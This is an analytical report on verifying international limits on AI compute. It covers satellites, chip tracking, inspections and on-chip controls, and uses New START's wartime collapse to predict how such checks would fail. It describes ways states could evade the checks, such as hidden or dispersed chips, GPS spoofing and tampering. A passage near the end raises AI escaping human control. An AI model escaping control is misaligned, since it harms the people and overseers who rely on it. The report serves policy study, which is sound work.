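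Satellites cannot tell an AI data centre from an ordinary one, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025). Satellites can detect construction, and infrared images may show the steady temperature of a building full of running chips. Aircraft and drones would give sharper pictures, but they need access to the host country's airspace.

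Electricity records are also less useful for finding small data centres. A 10-megawatt site is easier to spot, though cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw constant power. A 100-kilowatt data centre, which could run about 100 chips, uses no more electricity than an ordinary mid-sized business. The host could also keep the site's power use out of the utility's records altogether by generating electricity there.

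A state determined to hide a data center might build it underground or underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that hiding one underwater would be difficult because few firms make suitable pressure vessels, other countries can track the ships that lay power cables, and the hardware needs frequent hands-on repairs during large training runs. A data center in a mine would be much easier to maintain. An owner could also spread the chips over many small sites. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models this way with little loss of efficiency. If so, finding the largest buildings would not be enough to verify an agreement.

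Instead of searching for buildings, inspectors could record each new AI chip at the factory and later check a random sample at the chips' declared addresses. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced chips, and only three firms make the fast memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors tracked chips well, states would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began.

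That first search would be difficult. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but has matched only about 15 percent of the total to particular data centres. It focused on large, visible sites and used public sources, so governments could find more. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect around a million chips to remain unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on what a violator could have hidden. At the rate assumed above, about a thousand of those chips could reach MIRI's limit in 23 days.

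Chips could also report their own location. Scher and Thiergart consider the method fairly straightforward but easy to cheat, because an owner could tamper with the chip or feed it false GPS signals.

An enemy could use a declared list of data centre locations to choose targets. Baker and colleagues answer that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk. They take the example from Baker's 2023 paper on lessons from nuclear verification for AI treaties.

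### Inspecting data centres

On-site inspection is the most mature of the cooperative checks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable" and cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, as a common model. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) also describes on-site inspections as established, but invasive. It rates video inspections as less intrusive, and intrusive mainly while the equipment is being set up.

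An inspector can count chips and check their serial numbers or seals, but can't tell by looking whether the chips are being used to serve customers or to train a banned model. A visit to a missile base reveals much more, because the treaty limits the number of warheads, which inspectors can count. When inspections are periodic, the owner can also change what the chips are doing between visits.

The MIRI draft would move chips into monitored sites and give inspectors continuing physical access to them. If inspectors could not determine what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

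### Checking what the chips are doing

The checking side can let the chips keep running only if it has evidence of each computation. The owner could declare the code, data and intermediate results of a training run. Inspectors would then rerun random segments on other chips and see whether the results roughly matched. The owner would have to commit to a full account before learning which part inspectors would examine, as in New START's warhead inspections. If 5 percent of the segments were false and each rerun reliably exposed a false one, 50 random reruns would have a 92 percent chance of catching at least one.

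An owner might invent records that pass the test, and researchers have not fully solved this problem. The records would also contain some of a company's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues therefore propose a shared computing site with two layers of security. The inspecting side would supply and protect the machines so that the host could not tamper with the test. The host would control everything leaving the building so that little more than the test result got out.

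Reruns test only the work that the owner declares. To find undeclared work on known chips, inspectors could install power meters to estimate the total computing and compare it with the declared total. If the meters were accurate to within 5 percent at a site with 100,000 chips, the owner could secretly use the equivalent of 5,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ operations in under five days. Reaching a limit of 10²⁷ would take more than twelve years.

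Other devices would record data instead of power. Devices between individual chips would reveal the most, but installing them would require redesigning some of the most advanced and secret parts of the hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic at a simpler place, the link between a group of chips and the outside world. This method would produce raw evidence for later checks, but it does not address hidden chips.

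The host would want proof that any such device is not a spying tool, and the inspectors would want proof that the host has not altered it. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides agree on a simple public design and take apart a random sample of the devices. For precise measurements, each chip might need its own device, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

Chips could do some of the checking themselves. Secure boot, a security feature that lets a chip start only with approved software, could make the chip sign a record of the code and data it used. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data without showing the data to each other. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot safety test with the AI company Anthropic.

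These features could give the most exact account of a chip's work, but they are not yet secure against a government that owns the chip and wants to cheat. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in such technologies from Intel and its rival AMD in 2024. Engineers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after a chip is made, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100 chips would cost about $120 billion.

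A chip could also be designed to run at full speed only if it regularly received permission. This lock would stop even hidden chips from doing banned work, unless someone broke it. But it could give a foreign government the power to shut down the host's computers, which the host would be unlikely to accept if it feared a war with that government. Baker and colleagues mention designs that require several parties to approve any shutdown, or that let the other side see requests for permission but not reject them.

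### Asking the staff

Violators need people as well as chips. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. Anyone on a team that size might report a violation or give an inconsistent answer in an interview. Builders, electricians and chip suppliers might also notice a data centre that their government had not declared.

Baker and colleagues consider these methods the easiest to use at short notice. They would also cover the research restrictions in the MIRI draft that chip monitors cannot check. For whistleblowing to work, staff would need to know what their employer had declared and to meet the inspectors regularly in private. A state could evade this by giving the secret work to a few loyal people under surveillance. This would become easier as AI took over more of the research and fewer employees knew what the chips were doing.

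### How soon the checks could be ready

Scher and colleagues believe the MIRI plan would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, though they concede the political will is missing. Harack and colleagues say that rules on the computations inside data centres can't be verified today but would be verifiable after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues give no date, but they expect that owners could get around the technical checks, both inside chips and beside them, until researchers make substantial progress.

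These judgements conflict less than they seem, because they are based on different assumptions about how much secrecy the checks must preserve. The MIRI plan relies on inspectors who stay close to the chips, and it allows some risk that they will learn secrets. Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use the same kinds of systems and that the checks must protect their information. An intrusive system could therefore start sooner than one that protects secrets, but it would require the kind of access that Russia refused in 2022.

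The sources disagree more directly about hidden chips. Baker and colleagues treat satellites as a supplement because a state can evade them. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on satellites more for large sites, but also think that whether an agreement can be verified at all will depend on the search for hidden chips. Their analysis makes the MIRI plan look optimistic, because satellites start to become reliable only at around 10,000 chips, more than 600 times the number that the plan would let anyone keep unmonitored. Scher and colleagues would fill the gap with intelligence, supply-chain records and surprise inspections, but it is hard to estimate from public information how well these would work together.

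The five-year estimate also depends on work that had barely begun when Harack and colleagues published the estimate in July 2025. That month, Baker and colleagues wrote that most of the specific technical problems were getting little or no attention. They listed $4.1 million in research grants in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices and an expected $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for related work, which is very little money for equipment that hostile governments would try to defeat.

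Export controls may provide the first large trial of these checks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes using many of them to enforce American restrictions on chip sales, and argues that the experience would help with later international agreements. Inspections would be easier to secure under export controls, because a foreign buyer may accept them as a condition of getting American chips, while an international agreement would require the United States and China to accept them on chips they already own.

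## What the sequence predicts for AI agreements in a comparable war

Even if the United States and China agreed to inspections of chips they already own, the agreement might not survive a war. What happened to New START suggests which parts would fail first in a war like the one in Ukraine. A war is comparable if one party to the agreement is fighting a country that another party arms, and the two parties avoid fighting each other. The definition includes the supply of arms because that was Putin's main grievance. He suspended New START over continuing American aid to Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *Getting the Most Out of New START Before It Expires*.

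A Chinese attack on Taiwan would be comparable if the United States sent weapons but kept its own forces out. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) reports that many analysts put the chance of an invasion within ten years at 10 percent or more. Because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, such a war could change how many chips each side could get, and the West would lose more than China, according to *Superintelligence Strategy*. An American war against a country armed by China would also be comparable. The United States would then have the stronger reason to keep foreign inspectors out of its data centres.

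Direct war between the parties would damage an agreement more. Almost everything that needs cooperation would probably stop at once, and each side might bomb the other's data centres or attack the satellites that watch them. One encouraging precedent is that Russia and Ukraine, which have both signed the nuclear test ban treaty, kept sending monitoring data to the treaty's organisation in Vienna in 2022 while fighting each other, though neither army had much reason to attack a seismic station.

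### The predictions and what would refute them

The predictions in this table are inferences from the record of 2022 to 2026. The works on AI agreements discussed after the table supply facts and arguments but do not make these predictions.

| Prediction for a comparable war | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Talks and inspection visits stop within six months | Inspectors from the arming state are still visiting the warring state's data centres after six months |
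| Declarations of chips and training runs stop within about a year | The two sides still exchange full declarations after eighteen months |
| The warring party suspends the agreement without leaving, and promises to keep its limit | It withdraws, or drops the limit together with the checks |
| Restrictions on travel, payments or chips supply a reason or a pretext | It refuses access without citing any restriction, or admits inspectors despite heavy sanctions |
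| Sensors that report to an international body outlast the other cooperative checks | They go silent before the declarations stop |
| The limit lasts only while each side can check it alone or loses little by keeping it | Both sides keep a costly limit for years although neither can check it |

The last of these would be hard to refute during the war, because outsiders could not tell whether a government was keeping the limit. Evidence might come years later from archives or defectors.

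#### Talks and visits

The United States broke off the strategic stability dialogue within days of the invasion, and Russia closed its bases to inspectors less than six months later. An AI agreement would be more exposed to the loss of inspections than New START was, because most designs depend on inspectors at the site. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors and six include satellites.

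Koopmanschap and Barten consider monitored data centres the easier part of the problem, since in the worst case the authorities could cut the power. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, but they assessed only technical feasibility. In a war, the monitoring of declared data centres would probably fail first, because a government that turned inspectors away could use all its declared chips unobserved and would not need hidden ones.

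The same reasoning applies to the AI dialogue and the channel for reporting AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) likens both to Cold War confidence-building measures. In a comparable war, the dialogue would probably stop early. The reporting channel, if it was working by then, would probably continue, as the missile launch notices did, because reporting an accident exposes much less than admitting an inspector.

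#### Declarations

Russia stopped sending New START notifications on 28 February 2023, a year and four days after it invaded Ukraine. It sent them electronically, so closed airspace and visa problems did not force it to stop. Governments would also send declarations of chips and training runs electronically, so a government could continue for as long as it wanted and stop in a day.

How long countries kept sending declarations under an AI agreement might depend on who received them. Russia could withhold notifications from Washington alone. If members sent their declarations to an agency that shared them with all members, a government could not cut off an enemy without also cutting off neutral countries and allies. The prediction of about a year therefore applies to a bilateral agreement.

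#### Suspension without withdrawal

Russia suspended New START but never withdrew from it. The CFE Treaty fits the prediction less well, because Russia abandoned the limits when it suspended that treaty in 2007 and formally withdrew in 2023. Proposals for AI agreements have focused more on withdrawal than on suspension. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends letting a state leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken roughly that long, so the other members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

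A state that suspends an agreement gives no such notice. Russia stopped its notifications on the day it formally told Washington of the suspension. If a party to an AI agreement did the same, the others would lose the four months Finke wants them to have, and the suspending party could still claim the rights of a member.

Finke also describes a clause in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has signed. Under the clause, a state in an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends, even if it has given notice of withdrawal. This would not have affected Russia, which suspended New START but never tried to withdraw from it. An AI agreement would therefore need a separate rule on suspension. The rule could, for example, let the other members immediately stop sharing data with the suspending party and set a date by which that party must either return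 or leave.

#### Sanctions as a reason or a pretext

Western governments closed their airspace and tightened visa rules because Russia had invaded Ukraine. Inkstick's *Quit Playing Games With New START* argued that Russia should therefore stop blaming the United States for the consequences. That is fair as to responsibility, but the restrictions still gave Moscow a reason it could cite.

With AI, a government would already have a grievance before any war began. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that the companies that dominate the chip supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and that these producers already take part in export controls aimed at China. A war would almost certainly bring tighter controls. China could then say that it would not open its data centres to a country trying to cut off their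 supply of chips.

The strictest draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, has a related weakness because it relies partly on sanctions and visa bans for enforcement, the kinds of measures that Russia said kept its inspectors at home. Negotiators could reduce the problem by exempting travel, payments and replacement parts for inspections from all sanctions in advance, and by specifying flight routes. A government might still refuse inspections, but it would find it harder to blame sanctions or travel restrictions.

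#### Sensors that report to an international body

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) points out that arms control verification ranges from the very intrusive checks of the INF Treaty to the test ban's entirely remote monitoring network. Russia kept its test-ban stations running throughout the war. Its own specialists operated them, the data went to more than 180 states, and the recordings revealed little about the fighting.

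An AI sensor might satisfy the first two conditions but not the last. A meter that recorded a data centre's power use could show when a military's systems were busiest. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* warns that even summary reports may reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments or the reliability of a country's computing base. It adds that an adversary could learn more from stored reports later, with better AI. In 2019 several Russian stations stopped transmitting when their data might have exposed a weapon. This prediction is therefore less certain than the one about visits, and is most likely to hold for sensors at chip factories and purely civilian sites.

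#### The limit itself

New START's limits probably lasted because American intelligence could rule out Russian deployments far above them, and because they restrained the United States as well as Russia. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes basing future nuclear agreements on remote sensing, with enough openness that a significant build-up could be detected without on-site inspections.

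An AI agreement could copy that approach by limiting the number or size of large data centres. Such a limit might last for some time after the inspectors left. A ban on training runs above a certain size would be much weaker, because a data centre looks the same in satellite images whether its chips are used to serve customers or to train a forbidden model.

A limit that survives may also be worth less than it seems. Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, calls New START a "hollow shell" after February 2023 and wants any new US-Russian treaty to focus on inspections and information sharing rather than numerical limits. "Hollow shell" is too harsh for New START, because each side could still check the other's compliance with the launcher limits, but it would fit an AI agreement that had kept only its ban on large training runs.

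### Where the analogy is weak

Several works on AI agreements draw on the START treaties in different ways. Finke calls the 1991 treaty "perhaps the closest international agreement" to a limit on computing power, and notes that Russia suspended its successor, New START. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) reports that Russia and the United States both promised to keep to New START's limits, but that compliance became hard to confirm without verification. *Proving the Negative* accepts the analogy for methods but not for strategy. Some nuclear agreements depended partly on each side accepting that it was vulnerable to the other's weapons, whereas a country that expected a lasting lead in AI might see no reason to accept limits.

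#### Data centres may serve the war

Most of the weapons under New START took no part in the war, but bombers based at Engels launched cruise missiles at Ukraine, so Putin's objection to inspectors was most convincing there. A large data centre could resemble Engels more than a missile silo. *Proving the Negative* notes that the same cluster of chips may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Armies have already used AI tools in Ukraine and the Middle East.

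A war could make an AI agreement's limit harder to keep, as well as its inspections. A few hundred extra nuclear warheads would not have helped Russia take a Ukrainian town. A better AI model might help an army choose targets or attack computer networks within weeks, so an AI limit could hold back a warring government's military much more than New START's limit held back Russia's. The governments could reduce this problem by putting military computing in separate buildings outside the agreement, but a government could then more easily hide a banned training run in them.

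#### Software leaves little to count

Nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome in advance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that chips are physical objects but are not radioactive, so border guards cannot find them with the detectors they use for nuclear material.

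After the suspension, the United States still knew roughly how many missiles Russia had and how many warheads each type could carry, so it could estimate the most warheads Russia could have deployed. A count of chips gives a much looser upper bound on AI capability, because better algorithms let the same chips produce a more capable model. A government could keep to the number of chips it had declared and still build a model more capable than the limit was meant to allow.

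#### Companies hold the information

The two militaries owned the weapons that New START covered and the records about them, whereas private companies run most large American data centres. In the hypothetical agreement in *Proving the Negative*, national law would oblige AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of computing clusters to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A government at war could repeal that law or order the companies to stop reporting.

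Private ownership could also slow the collapse. Companies rent computing power in other countries, whose governments might keep collecting records. Staff may leak information, and firms that want foreign customers have a commercial reason to show that they are following the rules. But if a company supplied one of the armies with AI, the other side would treat it as part of the war. No private company was in a comparable position under New START.

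#### There would be no long record to fall back on

When Russia stopped sending data, American analysts already had the results of 328 inspections by the two sides and more than 25,000 notifications. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes over fifty years of international nuclear monitoring under more than a dozen agreements with verification requirements. An AI agreement might be only a year old when a war began, which would leave analysts with a much shorter record to work from.

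Analysts would then have little idea what normal behaviour looked like, and might be unable to tell a routine move of chips from preparations to break out of the limit. Their records would also go out of date faster, because companies replace AI chips after a few years and keep building new data centres, while Russian missiles stay in service for decades.

### A year without data

Without Russian data after February 2023, Washington became less sure of the exact warhead count but could still rule out a large build-up.

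AI changes much faster. One measure is task length, the time human experts need for tasks that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calculated from the results of METR, a research non-profit, that this length had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024 for software tasks at an 80 percent success rate, as it reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Over a year that gives

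2^(12 / 4.2) ≈ 7.2

If a model could handle a one-hour task at the start of the year, a model at the end of the year would handle a task of about seven hours. AISI itself estimated slower growth for cybersecurity tasks, with a doubling every eight months in its November 2025 estimate and every 4.7 months in its February 2026 revision. The table uses the fastest and slowest of these rates.

| Time since Russia stopped sending data | US judgement of Russia's deployed warheads | Growth in AI task length, doubling every 4.2 months | Growth in AI task length, doubling every 8 months |
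|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months (end of 2023) | Likely did not exceed the limit | 5 times | 2.4 times |
| 22 months (end of 2024) | May have exceeded it by a small number at times | 38 times | 7 times |

The warhead column shows what American intelligence thought Russia had done, while the AI columns show what a frontier developer could have done in the same time. A fairer comparison would use what Russia could have done. On the estimates Knox uses, Russia could have increased the number of warheads on its missiles by about half, from 1,518 to 2,246, but would have needed several years to load them all. Even at the slower rate, AI task length would nearly triple in one year.

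The sevenfold figure probably overstates what a violator could achieve. It reflects the progress of a whole industry that was building data centres and sharing ideas, while a government cut off by war might have neither new chips nor foreign research. An AI that can complete tasks seven times as long is also not seven times as dangerous, and AISI cautions that its exponential curve is not a forecast. But a government that had suspended the agreement could use all its declared data centres, so it would be much better placed than a cheat with a few hidden chips.

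#### How much time a warning would leave

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the same problem for two countries that have agreed to pause AI development, with the leader six months ahead. If the follower secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up, because about four-fifths of its progress at first comes from the leader's ideas, and it has fewer of these left to use as the gap closes. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two, even if neither side has cheated until then, because both countries keep adding computing power during the pause.

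In Gan's example of a pause, an inspection system that takes ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later. The United States went more than 35 months without Russian data before New START expired. The follower in Gan's example could have caught up within that time, whenever it started.

Gan then asks when both countries would accept enough monitoring to deter cheating. The condition is

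ξ / w ≤ m ≤ g / η

Here m is the intensity of monitoring, measured as the expected number of findings a month if someone is cheating, and w is the number of months in which a warning is still useful. ξ (xi) is the temptation to cheat, g is each country's gain from cooperating, and η (eta) is the cost of a unit of monitoring. Gan's example sets ξ at 0.383, g at 1.5 and η at 27. When w is 12 months, m must be between 0.032 and 0.056, so an agreement is possible. The two bounds meet when w falls to 6.9 months, about 19 months into the pause.

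War could close that gap immediately. If monitoring took twice the resources, the most monitoring the countries would accept would fall to 0.028, which is too little to deter cheating even on the first day. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the danger that inspectors will learn military secrets. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that this danger rises sharply in wartime, so adding it to Gan's model makes the agreement look more fragile. Gan does not draw this conclusion, which comes from combining the two works. Gan's payoffs are also illustrative, so the numbers show how the mechanism works but can't predict when a real agreement would fail.

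### Automatic checks and shared fear

Supporters of AI agreements could answer that checks on AI would be faster and more automatic than New START's. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that if devices in the chips report almost in real time, a state that breaks the agreement may have only hours to do something decisive. It could not build a large lead in secret, so it would gain less by cheating.

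Faster reporting would help against hidden violations, but Russia did not hide its suspension. The United States knew the same day that the notifications had stopped, and its countermeasures did not get Russia to resume them. Faster reporting gives a government more time to act, but the government still has to decide what to do. Panda and McKeon similarly argue that technology has sometimes limited nuclear verification, but that the main obstacles have been political.

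Chips that needed the other members' permission to keep working would be a bigger change. Finke describes proposals in which members hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. Russia lost only some information when it suspended New START, whereas a government that suspended such an AI agreement could lose the use of its computers. That might keep members from leaving in peacetime, but a government that expected a war would try to disable the controls beforehand, if it had accepted them at all.

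Fear of losing control of AI might also keep governments in an agreement. A government can feel safer with more warheads than its enemy, but an AI system that escaped human control could harm the country that built it. If leaders believed this, breaking the agreement would look dangerous to them even when they could get away with it. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) also presents cooperation as fairly promising, and suggests that agreements on AI in nuclear forces may have more potential than agreements on other AI or nuclear matters.

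Nuclear war was a shared fear too. Seven weeks before the invasion, Russia and the United States declared that it must never be fought, and a year later Russia had stopped almost all of New START's checks. Moscow had come to use Washington's fear of nuclear war as leverage. Russia Matters describes how Washington kept stressing the need to reduce nuclear risk while Moscow suggested that progress on the treaty depended on concessions in the war.

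The nuclear record suggests that a shared fear can keep some arms control in place during a war. Russia kept sending the launch notices that protected both countries from a mistaken attack, and it did not start a large build-up. Fear of uncontrolled AI would therefore probably help preserve incident reports and the limit more than inspections. How much it helped would depend on whether leaders at war feared losing control of AI more than they feared losing the war.

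### How little one case can prove

All these predictions rest largely on one war in which the same Russian leadership made most of the decisions, so the measures that stopped or survived are not independent cases. Factors other than the war also contributed, since inspections had stopped before it because of COVID-19 and China's nuclear build-up helped prevent New START's extension, as Perry World House notes.

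The estimated chance that inspections would fail in a comparable war depends heavily on which past cases count as comparable. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that something will happen next time when almost nothing else is known. It adds one to the number of times the event has happened, adds two to the number of cases, and divides the first total by the second. Inspections failed in the one clearly comparable war, which gives (1 + 1) / (1 + 2), or 67 percent. Russian inspectors still visited NATO forces during the Kosovo war of 1999, and New START inspections continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. If those cases also count, the estimate falls to (1 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 40 percent.

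A good reason to leave both out is that outside military aid was far smaller in each than in Ukraine after 2022. They still suggest that the amount of aid may matter more than the fighting itself.

Specialists who followed New START had a mixed record of forecasting its fate. The Arms Control Association's *Restoring Russian-U.S. Arms Control* recalls an expectation that inspections would eventually resume despite the war, but they never did. In 2023, the Deep Cuts Commission correctly judged it most likely that the suspension would last until the treaty expired, with no serious talks in the meantime. Its forecast was easier because Russia had already announced the suspension, and anyone forecasting the fate of an AI agreement before a war would have no such announcement to go on.

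A crisis short of war could provide some evidence earlier. For example, if China blockaded Taiwan, and the United States and China cancelled their AI dialogue but kept reporting incidents to each other, that would fit the nuclear pattern. If they stopped the incident reports first, the launch notices would look like a poor guide to AI agreements.
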